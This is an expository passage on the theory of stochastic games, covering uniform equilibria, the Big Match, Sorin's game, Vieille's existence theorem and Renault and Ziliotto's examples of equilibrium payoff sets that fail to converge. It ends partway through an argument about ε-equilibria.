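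The supplement also contains a two-player prisoner's dilemma with two states. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 in the first state and 3 in the second, and mutual defection gives 0 and 2. The state stays the same with probability 1/3 if the players choose the same action and 1/2 otherwise. At δ = 2/3, the algorithm computes the equilibrium payoff sets in 0.37 seconds. The set has six corners when play starts in the first state and four when it starts in the second. Permanent cooperation gives each player 19/11 starting from the first state and 25/11 starting from the second.

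With three players, the equilibrium payoff set can have infinitely many corners, even in a game with one state and δ = 1/2. But Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille prove in *On the limit perfect public equilibrium payoff set in repeated and stochastic games* that, for a class of finite stochastic games, the limit set for pure strategies is a convex polytope, which has finitely many corners. If the players may randomise, the limit set can fail to be a polytope, even with two players and one state.

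## Strategies that are near-equilibria for every sufficiently patient pair of players

In the results so far, the players know δ, and their equilibrium strategies may change with δ. But people rarely know exactly how patient they or their opponents are. A uniform equilibrium drops the assumption that players know δ by requiring a single pair of strategies to be nearly optimal, though not necessarily exactly optimal, for all δ near 1.

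An ε-equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. Renault and Ziliotto call a payoff pair u a uniform equilibrium payoff if, for every ε > 0, there are one pair of strategies and one threshold below 1 such that, at every δ above the threshold,

- the strategies form an ε-equilibrium, and
- their payoff is within ε of u.

E∞ denotes the set of these payoffs. In an ordinary repeated game, E∞ is the set of all feasible and individually rational payoffs. In the one-state prisoner's dilemma, for example, (1.25, 0.5) belongs to E∞ because the players can repeat the same four-stage cycle at every δ.

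With several states, E∞ can differ from the limit of E(δ), because the strategies used to define E∞ cannot change with δ but may leave the players small gains from deviating. A gain of 1 at a single stage raises a player's overall payoff by at most 1 − δ. An exact equilibrium allows no such gains, but for any fixed ε, the number that an ε-equilibrium allows grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

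### The Big Match

A uniform equilibrium also needs punishments that work at every δ near 1, and whether these exist is a question about zero-sum games. A zero-sum game has a uniform value v if, for every ε > 0, each player has a single strategy that secures v to within ε at every δ close enough to 1. The standard test case is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. The entries are player 1's payoffs.

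| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1 forever | 0 forever |
| B | 0, and play continues | 1, and play continues |

At each stage player 1 guesses what player 2 will do, choosing T to guess L and B to guess R. A correct guess earns 1. But the first time player 1 guesses L, the result of that guess becomes the payoff at every later stage.

The discounted value is 1/2 at every δ. Player 2 secures it by choosing L and R with equal probability, since T and B then both earn 1/2 on average. Suppose player 1 chooses T with probability s, and that the game is worth 1/2 if play continues. With λ = 1 − δ, player 1 gets

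s + (1 − s)(1 − λ)/2 against L and (1 − s)(1 + λ)/2 against R.

These are equal, at 1/2, when s = λ/(1 + λ). *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) gives the same probability s. Player 1 chooses T about once in 101 stages at δ = 0.99, and about once in 1,001 at δ = 0.999.

As δ approaches 1, this strategy approaches one that never chooses T. Player 2 can reply to that limit strategy with L forever, so player 1 earns 0. A strategy designed for a fixed δ also fails when the players are more patient. The one for δ = 0.99 secures 1/2 at that discount factor, but if δ is 0.9999 and player 2 always plays R, player 1 eventually chooses T and gets 0 from then on, which makes the overall payoff about 0.01.

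Player 1 could let the probability of T depend on the date, but Renault notes that no such strategy secures a positive payoff for all patient players. Player 2 can play R until there is almost no chance left that player 1 will ever choose T, and then play L forever. If player 1 chose T while player 2 was playing R, the payoff is 0 from then on. Otherwise player 1 almost certainly keeps choosing B against L, which also earns 0. Player 2 plays R for a fixed number of stages, so player 1's payoffs in those stages hardly count when δ is close to 1.

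The difficulty comes from opponents who change their behaviour over time. If player 2 chose L with the same probability y at every stage, player 1 could toss a fair coin once to decide between choosing T immediately and choosing B forever. The first plan would earn y and the second 1 − y, so the average would be 1/2 at every δ.

### A strategy that watches the opponent

Blackwell and Ferguson solved the Big Match in 1968 by making the probability of T depend on what player 2 has done. Choose a whole number M, and let m be the number of times player 2 has chosen R so far minus the number of times player 2 has chosen L. In the version that Renault presents, player 1 chooses T with probability

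1/(m + M + 1)².

With M = 9, this probability is 1/100 at the start. It falls to 1/400 once player 2 has chosen R ten more times than L, and rises to 1 once player 2 has chosen L nine more times than R. Player 1 earns well from B when player 2 mostly plays R, and so has little reason to risk T. If player 2 mostly plays L, player 1 earns little, but T is likely to succeed.

The proof first ignores what player 1 earns while play continues. Give player 1 a score of 1 if T has succeeded, 0 if it has failed, and 1/2 if player 1 has not yet chosen T. The expected score is at least M/(2(M + 1)) at every date, whatever player 2 does. Suppose this holds from the next stage on, for every starting value of M. If player 2 now plays L, T succeeds with probability 1/(M + 1)², and otherwise player 1 continues as if with M − 1. The expected score is at least

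1/(M + 1)² + [1 − 1/(M + 1)²] · (M − 1)/(2M) = M/(2(M + 1)).

If player 2 plays R, T fails with probability 1/(M + 1)², and otherwise player 1 continues as if with M + 1. The expected score is at least

[1 − 1/(M + 1)²] · (M + 1)/(2(M + 2)) = M/(2(M + 1)).

Both choices give the same bound, so player 2 cannot lower it by changing behaviour at a well-chosen moment.

It remains to compare the score with actual earnings. While play continues, player 2 has chosen L at most M more times than R, so player 1 has earned 1 in nearly half of the stages or more. The shortfall is at most M/2 in total. Player 1's average payoff over the first n stages is therefore at least

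M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2n).

Neyman (2026) observes in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* that any payoff whose stage weights never increase over time is a weighted average of such n-stage averages. This includes discounted payoffs, for which the last term becomes M(1 − δ)/2. With M = 9, player 1 is guaranteed at least 0.405 at δ = 0.99 and 0.4455 at δ = 0.999, and the bound tends to 0.45 as δ approaches 1. A larger M brings the limit closer to 1/2, but δ must then be higher for the guarantee to be substantial. The uniform value is therefore 1/2, although player 1 has no single strategy that secures exactly 1/2 for all δ near 1.

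### Adjusting an artificial discount rate

Kohlberg (1974) extended the result to all zero-sum games with one non-absorbing state, and Mertens and Neyman (1981) extended it to all zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions. In Mertens and Neyman's strategy, player 1 plays each stage using the stationary strategy that is optimal for some discount rate λ, then changes λ in response to what happened.

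Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy already has this form. It chooses T with probability 1/(m + M + 1)², which is optimal in the Big Match when λ = 1/((m + M + 1)² − 1). Each R earns player 1 half a point more than the value of 1/2, and each L half a point less, so player 1 has outperformed the value by m/2 in total. As this total grows, λ falls, so player 1 plays more patiently.

In general, player 1 keeps a running total d. Suppose all stage payoffs are between 0 and 1. After a stage with payoff g that leads to state k′, player 1 changes d to

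d + g − v(k′) + 4ε,

where v(k′) is the value of state k′ at the current artificial rate. If the result is below the starting level of d, player 1 resets it to that level. The new λ is a decreasing function of d. Good payoffs therefore make player 1 more patient, and bad payoffs make player 1 less patient.

The proof has to show that player 1 does not earn well for a while and end up in a bad state. Optimal play at rate λ ensures that, on average,

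λg + (1 − λ)v(k′) ≥ v(k),

where k is the current state. The value of the state can therefore fall only if today's payoff exceeds the value of the new state, and then by at most λ(g − v(k′)) on average. The running total records the same excess. Mertens and Neyman show that the value of the current state, minus a small correction that depends on λ, rises on average by at least 2ελ per stage. It cannot exceed 1, which has two consequences. The current state is on average almost as valuable as the starting state at every later date. The artificial rates also have a bounded expected sum, so d is at its lowest level in only a bounded number of stages on average.

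At all other stages, the change in d is the payoff minus the value of the new state, plus 4ε. Since d never falls below its starting level, player 1's long-run average payoff is at most slightly below the average value of the states visited. In Renault's version of the proof, the total loss is at most 8ε once the game is long enough.

Changing λ during play also changes the values, and the proof needs each such change to be at most ελ. To bound these changes, the proof uses Bewley and Kohlberg's series in fractional powers of λ, which limits how fast the value can vary near λ = 0.

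Every finite zero-sum game thus has a uniform value, equal to the limit of its discounted values. So in a two-player game with general payoffs, each player has a single punishment strategy that holds the other to within ε of the limit minmax payoff for every δ near 1.

### How much a player must remember

A player using these strategies needs to remember only the running total, but the number of possible totals grows in proportion to the number of stages. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, reduce this number to one proportional to log n for the first n stages, so going from a million stages to a trillion only doubles it.

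In their strategy, player 1 rounds the total to a geometric scale on which each level is 1 + ε/9 times the one below. After most stages the level stays the same. With a small probability it moves one step up or down, and these probabilities are chosen so that the expected change matches Mertens and Neyman's rule. Computer scientists use a similar method to count large numbers of events approximately with little memory. The logarithmic bound holds with probability close to 1 for all n, or with certainty if the rule for updating the level may also depend on the stage number.

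The strategy works even if player 2 can see the current level, which Hansen and colleagues call public memory. A finite number of public memory states is not enough. In the Big Match, if player 1 uses only finitely many, then for any ε > 0 player 2 has a reply that keeps player 1's average payoff below ε in all sufficiently long games. A finite number is enough in the Big Match if player 1 can hide the memory state and knows the date. Hansen and colleagues leave open whether finite private memory is enough in every stochastic game.

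### Sorin's game

For general payoffs, a limit of discounted equilibrium payoffs is not always a uniform equilibrium payoff. *Asymptotic Properties of a Non-Zero Sum Stochastic Game* (Sorin, 1986) gives a game in which no such limit is a uniform equilibrium payoff.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | (1, 0) forever | (0, 2) forever |
| B | (0, 1), and play continues | (1, 0), and play continues |

Player 1's payoffs are those of the Big Match, so player 1's minmax payoff is 1/2. If player 2 always plays L with probability t, player 2 earns 2(1 − t) on average from the moment player 1 chooses T, and t on average at each stage at which player 1 chooses B. These payoffs are equal at t = 2/3, so playing L with that probability guarantees player 2 a payoff of 2/3. At a given δ, player 1 can hold player 2 to 2/3 by choosing T with probability λ/(2 + λ). A strategy like Blackwell and Ferguson's holds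 player 2 close to 2/3 for all δ near 1.

The feasible payoffs form the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). Those that give each player at least their minmax payoff form a smaller triangle with corners (1/2, 2/3), (1/2, 1) and (2/3, 2/3). Sorin proves that (1/2, 2/3) is the only discounted equilibrium payoff for every δ, and that the uniform equilibrium payoffs are exactly the opposite side of the smaller triangle, from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3). The discounted payoff is about 0.15 from the nearest uniform one. Under a folk theorem, every payoff in the smaller triangle would be an equilibrium payoff for patient players.

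To see why there is only one discounted equilibrium payoff, let s be the probability of T and t the probability of L at the first stage. Both players must randomise. If player 1 were sure to choose T, player 2 would choose R, and player 1 would get 0. If player 2 were sure to choose L, player 1 would choose T, and player 2 would want to switch to R. If player 2 were sure to choose R, player 1 would choose B. If player 1 were sure to choose B, player 2 would have to choose R at least sometimes, which earns player 2 nothing at that stage. In player 2's best equilibrium, the later payoff would then have to be higher than the best one, which is impossible.

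Let u be player 1's highest equilibrium payoff. Choosing T gives player 1 exactly t, so u = t. Choosing B gives player 1 a payoff of 1 today with probability 1 − t and at most u from tomorrow on. Since player 1 must be indifferent between T and B,

u ≤ λ(1 − u) + (1 − λ)u,

and therefore u ≤ 1/2. Now let w be player 2's highest equilibrium payoff. Player 2 must be willing to choose L, which pays only if player 1 chooses B, so s can be at most λ(1 − w)/(λ + (1 − λ)w). Player 2 must also be willing to choose R, which pays only if player 1 chooses T, so s must be at least λw/(2 − (1 − λ)w). Both conditions can hold only if w ≤ 2/3. Neither player can get more than their minmax payoff, and neither accepts less.

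### Why patience does not close the gap

In the discounted equilibrium, player 2 chooses L half the time and player 1 chooses T with probability λ/(2 + λ). The players' average stage payoffs are (1/2, 1/2) before player 1 chooses T and (1/2, 1) from then on. More patient players put less weight on early stages, but player 1 also takes longer to choose T. These effects offset exactly, so the stages before T carry 2/3 of the total weight at every δ. Player 2 therefore gets (2/3)(1/2) + (1/3)(1) = 2/3.

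In a uniform equilibrium, the wait cannot grow with patience, because the strategies are the same for all δ. If there were a substantial chance that player 1 never chose T, the players would at some point be almost certain to stay in the bottom row for good. Their payoffs from then on would add up to 1, which is less than the 7/6 total of their minmax payoffs, so at least one player could gain by deviating. Player 1 must therefore choose T with probability close to 1 within some fixed number of stages. Those stages carry almost no weight when δ is close enough to 1, so the equilibrium payoffs must be averages of (1, 0) and (0, 2). The averages that satisfy both minmax conditions are (a, 2(1 − a)) with a between 1/2 and 2/3.

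To reach such a payoff, player 2 chooses L with probability a at every stage. Player 1 uses a version of Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy that makes T more likely when the frequency of L so far is above a, and less likely when it is below a. Player 2 would like player 1 to choose T exactly when player 2 chooses R, but player 1's strategy keeps the probability of this at most about 1 − a. If player 2 tries to keep player 1 from ever choosing T, the long-run frequency of L can be at most about a, so player 2 earns at most about a per stage. This is no more than 2(1 − a), because a is at most 2/3.

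The plan is not an exact equilibrium. When a is above 1/2, this is because player 1 is impatient. With a = 0.6, player 1 earns 0.6 on average after choosing T but only 0.4 per stage before, so player 1 would rather choose T immediately. Player 2 would then choose R. Player 1 can still wait in a uniform equilibrium, because each stage of waiting reduces player 1's payoff by only 0.2(1 − δ). At δ = 0.99999, waiting 1,000 stages reduces it by less than 0.002.

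### Every two-player game has a uniform equilibrium payoff

Limits of discounted equilibrium payoffs may not be uniform equilibrium payoffs, so it was unclear whether every game has a uniform equilibrium payoff. Thuijsman and Vrieze proved in 1989 that every two-player game with only one non-absorbing state does. They followed stationary equilibria as δ approached 1 and constructed different ε-equilibria depending on how the stationary equilibria behaved. In 2000 Vieille proved existence for all two-player games with finitely many states and actions, in a two-step proof published in two papers.

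Vieille, in *Two-Player Stochastic Games I*, looks for sets of states in which the players can cooperate under the threat of punishment. Let C be such a set, and let the players use stationary strategies that keep play in C. A player who deviates can expect to be held to the minmax payoff of whatever state the deviation leads to. The highest payoff that a player can expect in this way, over all states in C and all actions, is that player's punishment level. Two kinds of set are useful:

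- C is solvable if the players can stay in it forever and both earn at least their punishment levels.
- C is controlled by a player if that player has an action that may take play out of C and after which both players' expected minmax payoffs are at least their punishment levels.

In the state of Sorin's game where play continues, suppose player 2 chooses L with probability a and player 1 chooses B. Player 1 can leave by choosing T, which gives expected payoffs of (a, 2(1 − a)). Player 1's punishment level is the larger of a and 1/2, and player 2's is 2/3. The exit satisfies both conditions exactly when a is between 1/2 and 2/3, so the payoffs from these exits form Sorin's whole segment.

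To leave a controlled set, the player in control takes the exit action with a small probability on each visit to a certain state. The other player could try to influence where play goes next by changing how often they take each of their own actions. The players therefore compare the observed frequencies with the agreed ones and switch to punishment if they differ too much after many visits. They also punish if play has not left the set after a very long time. Vieille uses these sets to turn the original game into a simpler one with the same states. Every uniform equilibrium payoff of the simpler game is also a uniform equilibrium payoff of the original.

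In the simpler game, both players earn 0 until play reaches an absorbing state. Player 2 gets a positive payoff in every absorbing state and can force play to reach one. The remaining difficulty is that the usual fixed-point theorems require continuous payoffs, and payoffs in this game can jump. If a player leaves a state with probability 0.001 per stage, very patient players get the same payoff as if the probability were 0.1, but at probability 0 play never leaves and they get 0. The second paper, *Two-player stochastic games. II*, uses a family of games with constraints indexed by ε to prove that all of these simpler games have uniform equilibrium payoffs.

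Simon (2011), in *A Proof of the Vieille result using a kind of discount factor*, gives a more elementary proof of the second step. Ordinary discounting penalises all delay equally, whereas Simon discounts only returns to the state where the player is deciding, however long play spends elsewhere. This still encourages player 2 to end the game, but it does not distort choices between actions that both leave the state for good. *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) extends Vieille's theorem from long-run averages to all bounded payoffs that satisfy a standard measurability condition and do not change when finitely many opening stages are removed.

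### Three or more players

According to Neyman, it was still unknown in July 2026 whether every finite game with three or more players has a uniform equilibrium payoff. Simon saw no way to extend the state-by-state discounting proof to three players. In 1999, Solan proved that three-player games with one non-absorbing state have such a payoff. The question remains open even for games with one non-absorbing state when there are four or more players, which *Absorbing Blackwell Games* (2022) calls a major open problem.

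A mediator, or correlation device, makes the problem easier. Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite game, with any number of players, has a uniform equilibrium payoff if the device sends each player a private message at every stage. Solan and Vohra showed the same year that messages sent before play begins are enough for games with one non-absorbing state.

*Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (Solan and Vieille, 2025) solves, without a mediator, a further class of games in which all players earn 0 until play stops and a positive amount afterwards. Two action combinations that are certain to keep play going are linked if they differ in only one player's action. The theorem applies when no connected group of these combinations is rectangular, where a rectangular group consists of all combinations of some set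 of actions for each player. For example, if two players keep play going with (a, c), (a, d) and (b, c), but (b, d) may stop it, the group is not rectangular. Starting from (a, c), neither player can stop play by switching to b or d alone, but they can by switching together. A companion paper by Solan and Vieille shows that if the players also see public random signals, a uniform equilibrium payoff exists in every game with this payoff structure, even with several non-absorbing states.

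The most recent progress concerns stopping games, in which each player decides when to stop and the first stop fixes everyone's payoff. The payoffs can vary randomly over time. In *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026) prove that every three-player stopping game in discrete time has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, as long as the payoffs satisfy a mild bound. They prove the same for any number of players if the players' information over time is rich enough to serve as a public lottery, for instance if everyone sees a fair coin toss at every stage. They do not know whether the result holds for more than three players without this condition. In continuous time, an earlier example shows that not every three-player stopping game has an approximate equilibrium.

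### Exact equilibrium for all high discount factors

Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, drop the tolerance of ε and call a strategy pair a Blackwell equilibrium if it is an exact equilibrium at every δ above some threshold. They study games with one state and require subgame perfection when the players see each other's actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever is a Blackwell equilibrium, because it is an equilibrium at every δ from 1/2 upwards.

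Punishments that require lotteries are a problem. Consider this one-state game.

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: T | 1, 3 | −1, 2 |
| Player 1: B | −1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by playing L and R with equal probability. But R always earns player 2 one less than L, so player 2 will randomise only if choosing R brings a later reward worth exactly 1 today. In the ordinary folk theorem, the size of this reward depends on δ. A fixed plan cannot provide the right reward for every δ near 1. A reward at the next stage, for example, would have to be 1/δ, which changes with δ. The present value of any fixed series of later rewards is a power series in δ with no constant term, and such a series cannot equal 1 throughout an interval.

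In a Blackwell equilibrium of this game, player 2 therefore never randomises. Player 1 can predict player 2's actions and choose the reply that earns 1, so player 1 always gets 1. Under the ordinary folk theorem, patient players can also reach payoffs such as (0.1, 2.55). Cavounidis and colleagues prove a folk theorem for Blackwell equilibria. In their theorem, the minmax payoff is calculated by letting a punisher randomise only over actions that are equally good for the punisher in the one-shot game. If the players see only noisy public signals and have no public lottery, then in almost all games they can randomise only by playing a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game.

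Every one-state game has a Blackwell equilibrium, since the players can repeat a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game forever. A game with several states may have none, even if it has a uniform equilibrium payoff. The Big Match and Sorin's game are both examples. In every equilibrium of the Big Match at a given δ, player 1 chooses T at the first stage with probability λ/(1 + λ). This probability differs for each δ, so no pair of strategies is an equilibrium for more than one δ. The same argument applies to Sorin's game, where the probability is λ/(2 + λ).

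## Two games with observed states whose equilibrium payoffs have no limit

The folk theorems for several states require the players to have similar prospects from every state, or at least some area of payoffs that they can sustain from all of them. Renault and Ziliotto construct two games without this property in which neither E(δ) nor E′(δ) converges, although both players see every state and every action. In both games the players must make an irreversible move at the right time, but they can only make it after a whole number of stages, and for most discount factors no whole number is exactly right.

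### A game with seven states

The first game starts in state k₁, where only player 1's action matters. If player 1 chooses T, the payoffs are (1/2, 0) now and forever. If player 1 chooses B, they are (1/2, 1/2) now, and play moves to k₂.

In k₂ only player 2's action matters. The payoffs in that stage are (1/2, 1/2) whichever action player 2 chooses. If player 2 plays L, the payoffs are (0, 1/2) in every later stage, and if player 2 plays R, the game moves to k₃, where both players act.

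| State k₃ | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: T | (1, 0), and play continues | (−1, −1) forever |
| Player 1: B | (−1, −1) forever | (0, 1) forever |

Each of the four payoffs that last forever has its own absorbing state, so the game has seven states. In k₃ the players need to coordinate. Player 1 prefers (T, L), which the players can repeat for as long as they like, and player 2 prefers (B, R), which is final. Before play reaches k₃, each player has one chance to take 1/2 per stage forever instead.

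For every δ, (1/2, 0) is a subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff. Player 1 chooses T at the start. If player 1 chose B instead, player 2 would choose L, because in k₃ the players would play (T, L) forever and player 2 would get 0. That plan for k₃ is credible, since a player who departs from it gets −1 forever.

To find the other equilibrium payoffs, take any δ above 0 and suppose that player 1 chooses B with positive probability. Player 1 must then expect at least 1/2 from B, because T guarantees 1/2. Player 2 must also expect at least 1/2 after B, because L guarantees that. Their payoffs add up to at most 1 in each stage, so each player gets exactly 1/2 after B, and the payoffs must add up to exactly 1 in every stage.

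This rules out L in k₂, after which the payoffs would add up to only 1/2. It also rules out any chance of (T, R) or (B, L) in k₃. Since the players randomise independently, they can be sure of avoiding those pairs only if neither of them randomises. They must therefore play (T, L) for a fixed number N of stages and then (B, R), or else play (T, L) forever. Playing (T, L) forever gives player 2 nothing. Switching after N stages is worth

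(1 − δᴺ, δᴺ)

from the moment play enters k₃, and this equals (1/2, 1/2) only if δᴺ = 1/2.

If there is such an N, the players have an equilibrium in which player 1 opens with B, player 2 replies with R, and they switch from (T, L) to (B, R) after N stages in k₃. (Renault and Ziliotto's text has player 1 open with T, but this is a misprint, since T would end the game.) Player 1 then gets 1/2 from both T and B, and can choose B with any probability b. The payoffs are (1/2, b/2). So for δ between 0 and 1,

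- if δᴺ = 1/2 for some whole number N, then E(δ) = E′(δ) = {1/2} × [0, 1/2], a vertical segment;
- otherwise, E(δ) = E′(δ) = {(1/2, 0)}, a single point.

Discount factors of both kinds occur arbitrarily close to 1, and the Hausdorff distance between the segment and the point is 1/2, so the sets of equilibrium payoffs have no limit as the discount factor tends to 1.

At δ = 0.99, for example, switching after 68 stages gives player 1 only 0.495 from k₃ on, so player 1 would choose T at the start. Switching after 69 stages gives player 2 only 0.4998, so player 2 would choose L in k₂. The only equilibrium payoff is therefore (1/2, 0). But at a discount factor of about 0.990005, switching after 69 stages gives each player exactly 1/2, and the whole segment consists of equilibrium payoffs.

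The same thing happens if the game lasts n stages and the players care about their average payoff. Player 1 gets 1/2 in each of the first two stages, and the other n − 2 stages are played in k₃. In a game of 100 stages, the players can play (T, L) in 49 of these stages and (B, R) in the other 49, so the equilibrium payoffs form the segment. In a game of 101 stages, they have 99 stages to divide, so one player must get less than half of them, and (1/2, 0) is the only equilibrium payoff. As n increases, the set of equilibrium payoffs alternates between the segment and the point.

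### Why the players cannot correct the timing

The example requires an irreversible switch. If (B, R) also kept play in k₃, then by the lemma for one-state games the players could get exactly (1/2, 1/2) at every δ above 1/2 by playing (T, L) and (B, R) in a suitable sequence. Fudenberg and Maskin used such sequences to show that patient players in a repeated game do not need a public lottery.

Even in a one-state game, the set of equilibrium payoffs can have gaps. *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games* (2010) gives an example in which the set of subgame-perfect payoffs is not convex at any δ unless the players have a public lottery. But where the folk theorem holds, any gaps shrink to nothing as δ approaches 1. In the seven-state game, the gap between (1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) does not shrink.

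The values of some zero-sum games with hidden states or infinitely many actions also fail to converge, and Renault suggests that "nasty cycles" among the states are responsible. He notes that there are some convergence results for zero-sum games without cycles. With general payoffs, convergence can fail even without cycles, since play in the seven-state game never returns to a state it has left.

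The example depends on its exact payoffs. If L in k₂ led to 0.51 per stage for player 2 instead of 0.5, the players would need at least 0.5 and 0.51 in k₃, which add up to more than 1. They would therefore never go there, and (1/2, 0) would be the only equilibrium payoff at every δ. A small change in the other direction does not restore convergence. With 0.49 in place of 0.5, the players can reach k₃ at every δ above 0.98, but a payoff such as (1/2, 1/4) still requires player 1 to be indifferent between T and B, which happens at only some discount factors.

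### A second game, which survives small changes in payoffs

Renault and Ziliotto's second game has one non-absorbing state. Player 1 has three actions and player 2 has two. They allow a range of payoffs, from which we can choose these:

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: T | (0, 0), and play continues | (−5, −5) forever |
| Player 1: M | (1, 1) forever | (0, 0) forever |
| Player 1: B | (−5, −5) forever | (3, 0) forever |

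If player 2 starts with L, player 1 can get a payoff of 1 forever by choosing M. Player 1 can also wait for a higher payoff under a plan in which the players choose (T, L) for N stages and then (B, R). This plan gives payoffs (3δᴺ, 0). Player 2 would get −5 instead of 0 by deviating.

Player 1 is willing to randomise between M and waiting only if the two are worth the same, which requires

δᴺ = 1/3.

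At these discount factors, player 1 can wait with any probability α, and the payoffs (1, 1 − α) form the vertical segment from (1, 0) to (1, 1). At δ = 0.99, player 1 is never indifferent. Waiting 109 stages is worth about 1.003, better than M, and waiting 110 stages is worth about 0.993, worse than M.

We still need to check that no other equilibrium fills the segment when δᴺ is never 1/3. If player 2 never chooses R, player 1 chooses M at once and the payoffs are (1, 1). Otherwise, we consider the first stage at which player 2 chooses R with positive probability. Player 1 will not wait and then choose M before that stage, because choosing M immediately gives the same payoff of 1 sooner.

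At that stage, player 1 must choose B with positive probability, since L is better for player 2 against both T and M. But player 1 can get at least 0 from M, so B is worth choosing only if player 2 plays L with probability at most 3/8. T would then give player 1 at most 3 · 3/8 − 5 · 5/8 = −2, so player 1 does not choose T, and the game ends there. Either the players choose (B, R) for certain, or both randomise, with player 1 choosing M with probability 5/6 and player 2 choosing L with probability 1/3, which gives (1/3, 0). The randomised ending can occur only at the first stage, because player 1 would not wait for a payoff of 1/3 when M gives 1.

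So at every δ, the equilibrium payoffs include (1, 1), (1/3, 0) and all the points (3δᴺ, 0) with 3δᴺ at least 1, where N can be 0. If δᴺ = 1/3 for some N, they also include the vertical segment. There are no others. As δ approaches 1, the points (3δᴺ, 0) fill the horizontal segment from (1, 0) to (3, 0) more and more finely. But (1, 1/2) is in E(δ) only when δᴺ = 1/3 for some N, and at all other δ it is at least 1/2 away from every equilibrium payoff. E(δ) therefore does not converge, and neither does E′(δ), because the two sets are the same in this game.

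Small changes in the payoffs only move the critical discount factors. For example, if (B, R) gives player 1 a payoff of 3.1 instead of 3, the condition becomes δᴺ = 1/3.1, which again holds at an infinite sequence of discount factors approaching 1. Renault and Ziliotto show that, for all the payoffs in the range they consider, every payoff from (1, 1/2) to (1, 1) is an equilibrium payoff at the critical discount factors. At other discount factors, at most one equilibrium payoff gives player 2 between 1/2 and 3/4.

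### How the games escape the folk theorems

From k₁, patient players in the first game can reach, at least approximately, any payoff in the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Player 1's minmax payoff is 1/2, and player 2's is 0 because player 1 can choose T. The payoffs that give each player at least their minmax payoff form a smaller triangle with corners (1/2, 0), (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). This triangle has positive area, but the equilibrium payoffs all lie on its left edge.

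The payoff (0.7, 0.2) is inside the smaller triangle. To get more than 1/2, player 1 must choose B. But once play reaches k₂, player 2's minmax payoff is 1/2 instead of 0, so player 2 will not accept a plan that gives less. Dutta's premise that minmax payoffs do not depend on the state therefore fails. The premise about the feasible set also fails, because each absorbing state has its own fixed payoff. For the same reason, no payoff is feasible from every state, and the theorem of Hörner and colleagues for games that are not irreducible does not apply.

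In the second game, player 1's minmax payoff is 1/3. Player 1 can punish player 2 by using only T and B. Player 2 then gets 0 while play continues or if the players choose (B, R), and −5 forever otherwise. Apart from the factor −5, this is the zero-sum game whose value contains a square root, so player 2's minmax payoff is −5/(1 + √λ), where λ = 1 − δ, and it tends to −5 as δ tends to 1. The set of feasible and individually rational payoffs from the initial state again has positive area, but the equilibrium payoffs do not fill it.

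The short-period folk theorem of Pęski and Wiseman allows several absorbing states, but it relies on the state changing rarely and on a public lottery. In Renault and Ziliotto's games, a single action can change the state immediately, and the players have no public lottery.

### A public coin

If a correlation device lets the players coordinate at random, whether the equilibrium payoffs have a limit depends on when the device can send messages. A normal-form device sends them only before play starts, whereas an extensive-form device can send new ones at every stage.

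In the first game, a coin tossed when play reaches k₃ is enough. If it lands heads, the players choose (T, L) forever, and if it lands tails, they choose (B, R) immediately. Neither wants to deviate, because a mismatch lowers both players' payoffs. Before the toss, each player expects 1/2, so player 1 is willing to choose B and player 2 to choose R. This works at every δ. With an extensive-form device, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly the segment {1/2} × [0, 1/2] at every δ above 0, because each player must still expect at least 1/2 after B and the payoffs still cannot sum to more than 1.

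The same coin does not help if the players see it before the game starts. After heads, player 2 knows that k₃ is worth 0 and chooses L in k₂. After tails, player 1 knows that k₃ is worth 0 and chooses T. Private messages do not help either. To be sure of avoiding a mismatch, both players must learn from their messages when the switch will happen. They then know what k₃ is worth before deciding whether to go there, and both will go only if δᴺ = 1/2. The set of normal-form correlated equilibrium payoffs therefore also fails to converge.

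In the second game, however, a public lottery before play is enough to restore convergence. Each outcome can select a different equilibrium, so the players can reach every average of equilibrium payoffs. At every δ, these averages form the triangle with corners (1/3, 0), (3, 0) and (1, 1), which contains the vertical segment. The lottery works here because neither player has to give up a safe payoff before following the selected equilibrium. So the second game's lack of a limit survives every small change in payoffs, but not the addition of a normal-form device. The first game still has no limit with such a device, though some small changes in payoffs restore convergence.

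The coin in k₃ is a particularly simple device. In *Rationality and Extensive Form Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, Solan (2000) studied devices that send each player a private signal at every stage, which may depend on earlier signals but not on the players' actions. He proved that letting the players communicate with each other or with the device adds no further equilibrium payoffs. In *Correlated Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Solan and Vieille call such a device autonomous, and they call it stationary if it draws its signals from the same distribution at every stage regardless of what has happened, as a fair coin tossed at every stage does.

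### Tolerating small gains

At δ = 0.99, the plan to switch after 69 stages fails because player 2 would gain about 0.00016 by leaving in k₂. If we allow ε-equilibria, which tolerate such small gains, the equilibrium payoff sets in the first game no longer jump.

Let N be the smallest integer with δᴺ ≤ 1/2. Then δᴺ⁻¹ is greater than 1/2, so δᴺ is greater than δ/2. If the switch comes after N stages, player 2's payoff therefore falls short of 1/2 by less than (1 − δ)/2, and player 1's payoff exceeds 1/2 by the same amount. That amount is at most ε if δ is at least 1 − 2ε. Player 2 can then go to k₃, and player 1 can choose B with any probability b, without either losing more than ε. So every point of the segment is close to an ε-equilibrium payoff.

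Nor can an ε-equilibrium lead far from the segment. Let (x, y) be its payoffs and b the probability of B. Player 1 can secure 1/2 by choosing T, and player 2 can secure b/2 by choosing L in k₂, so

x ≥ 1/2 − ε and y ≥ b/2 − ε.

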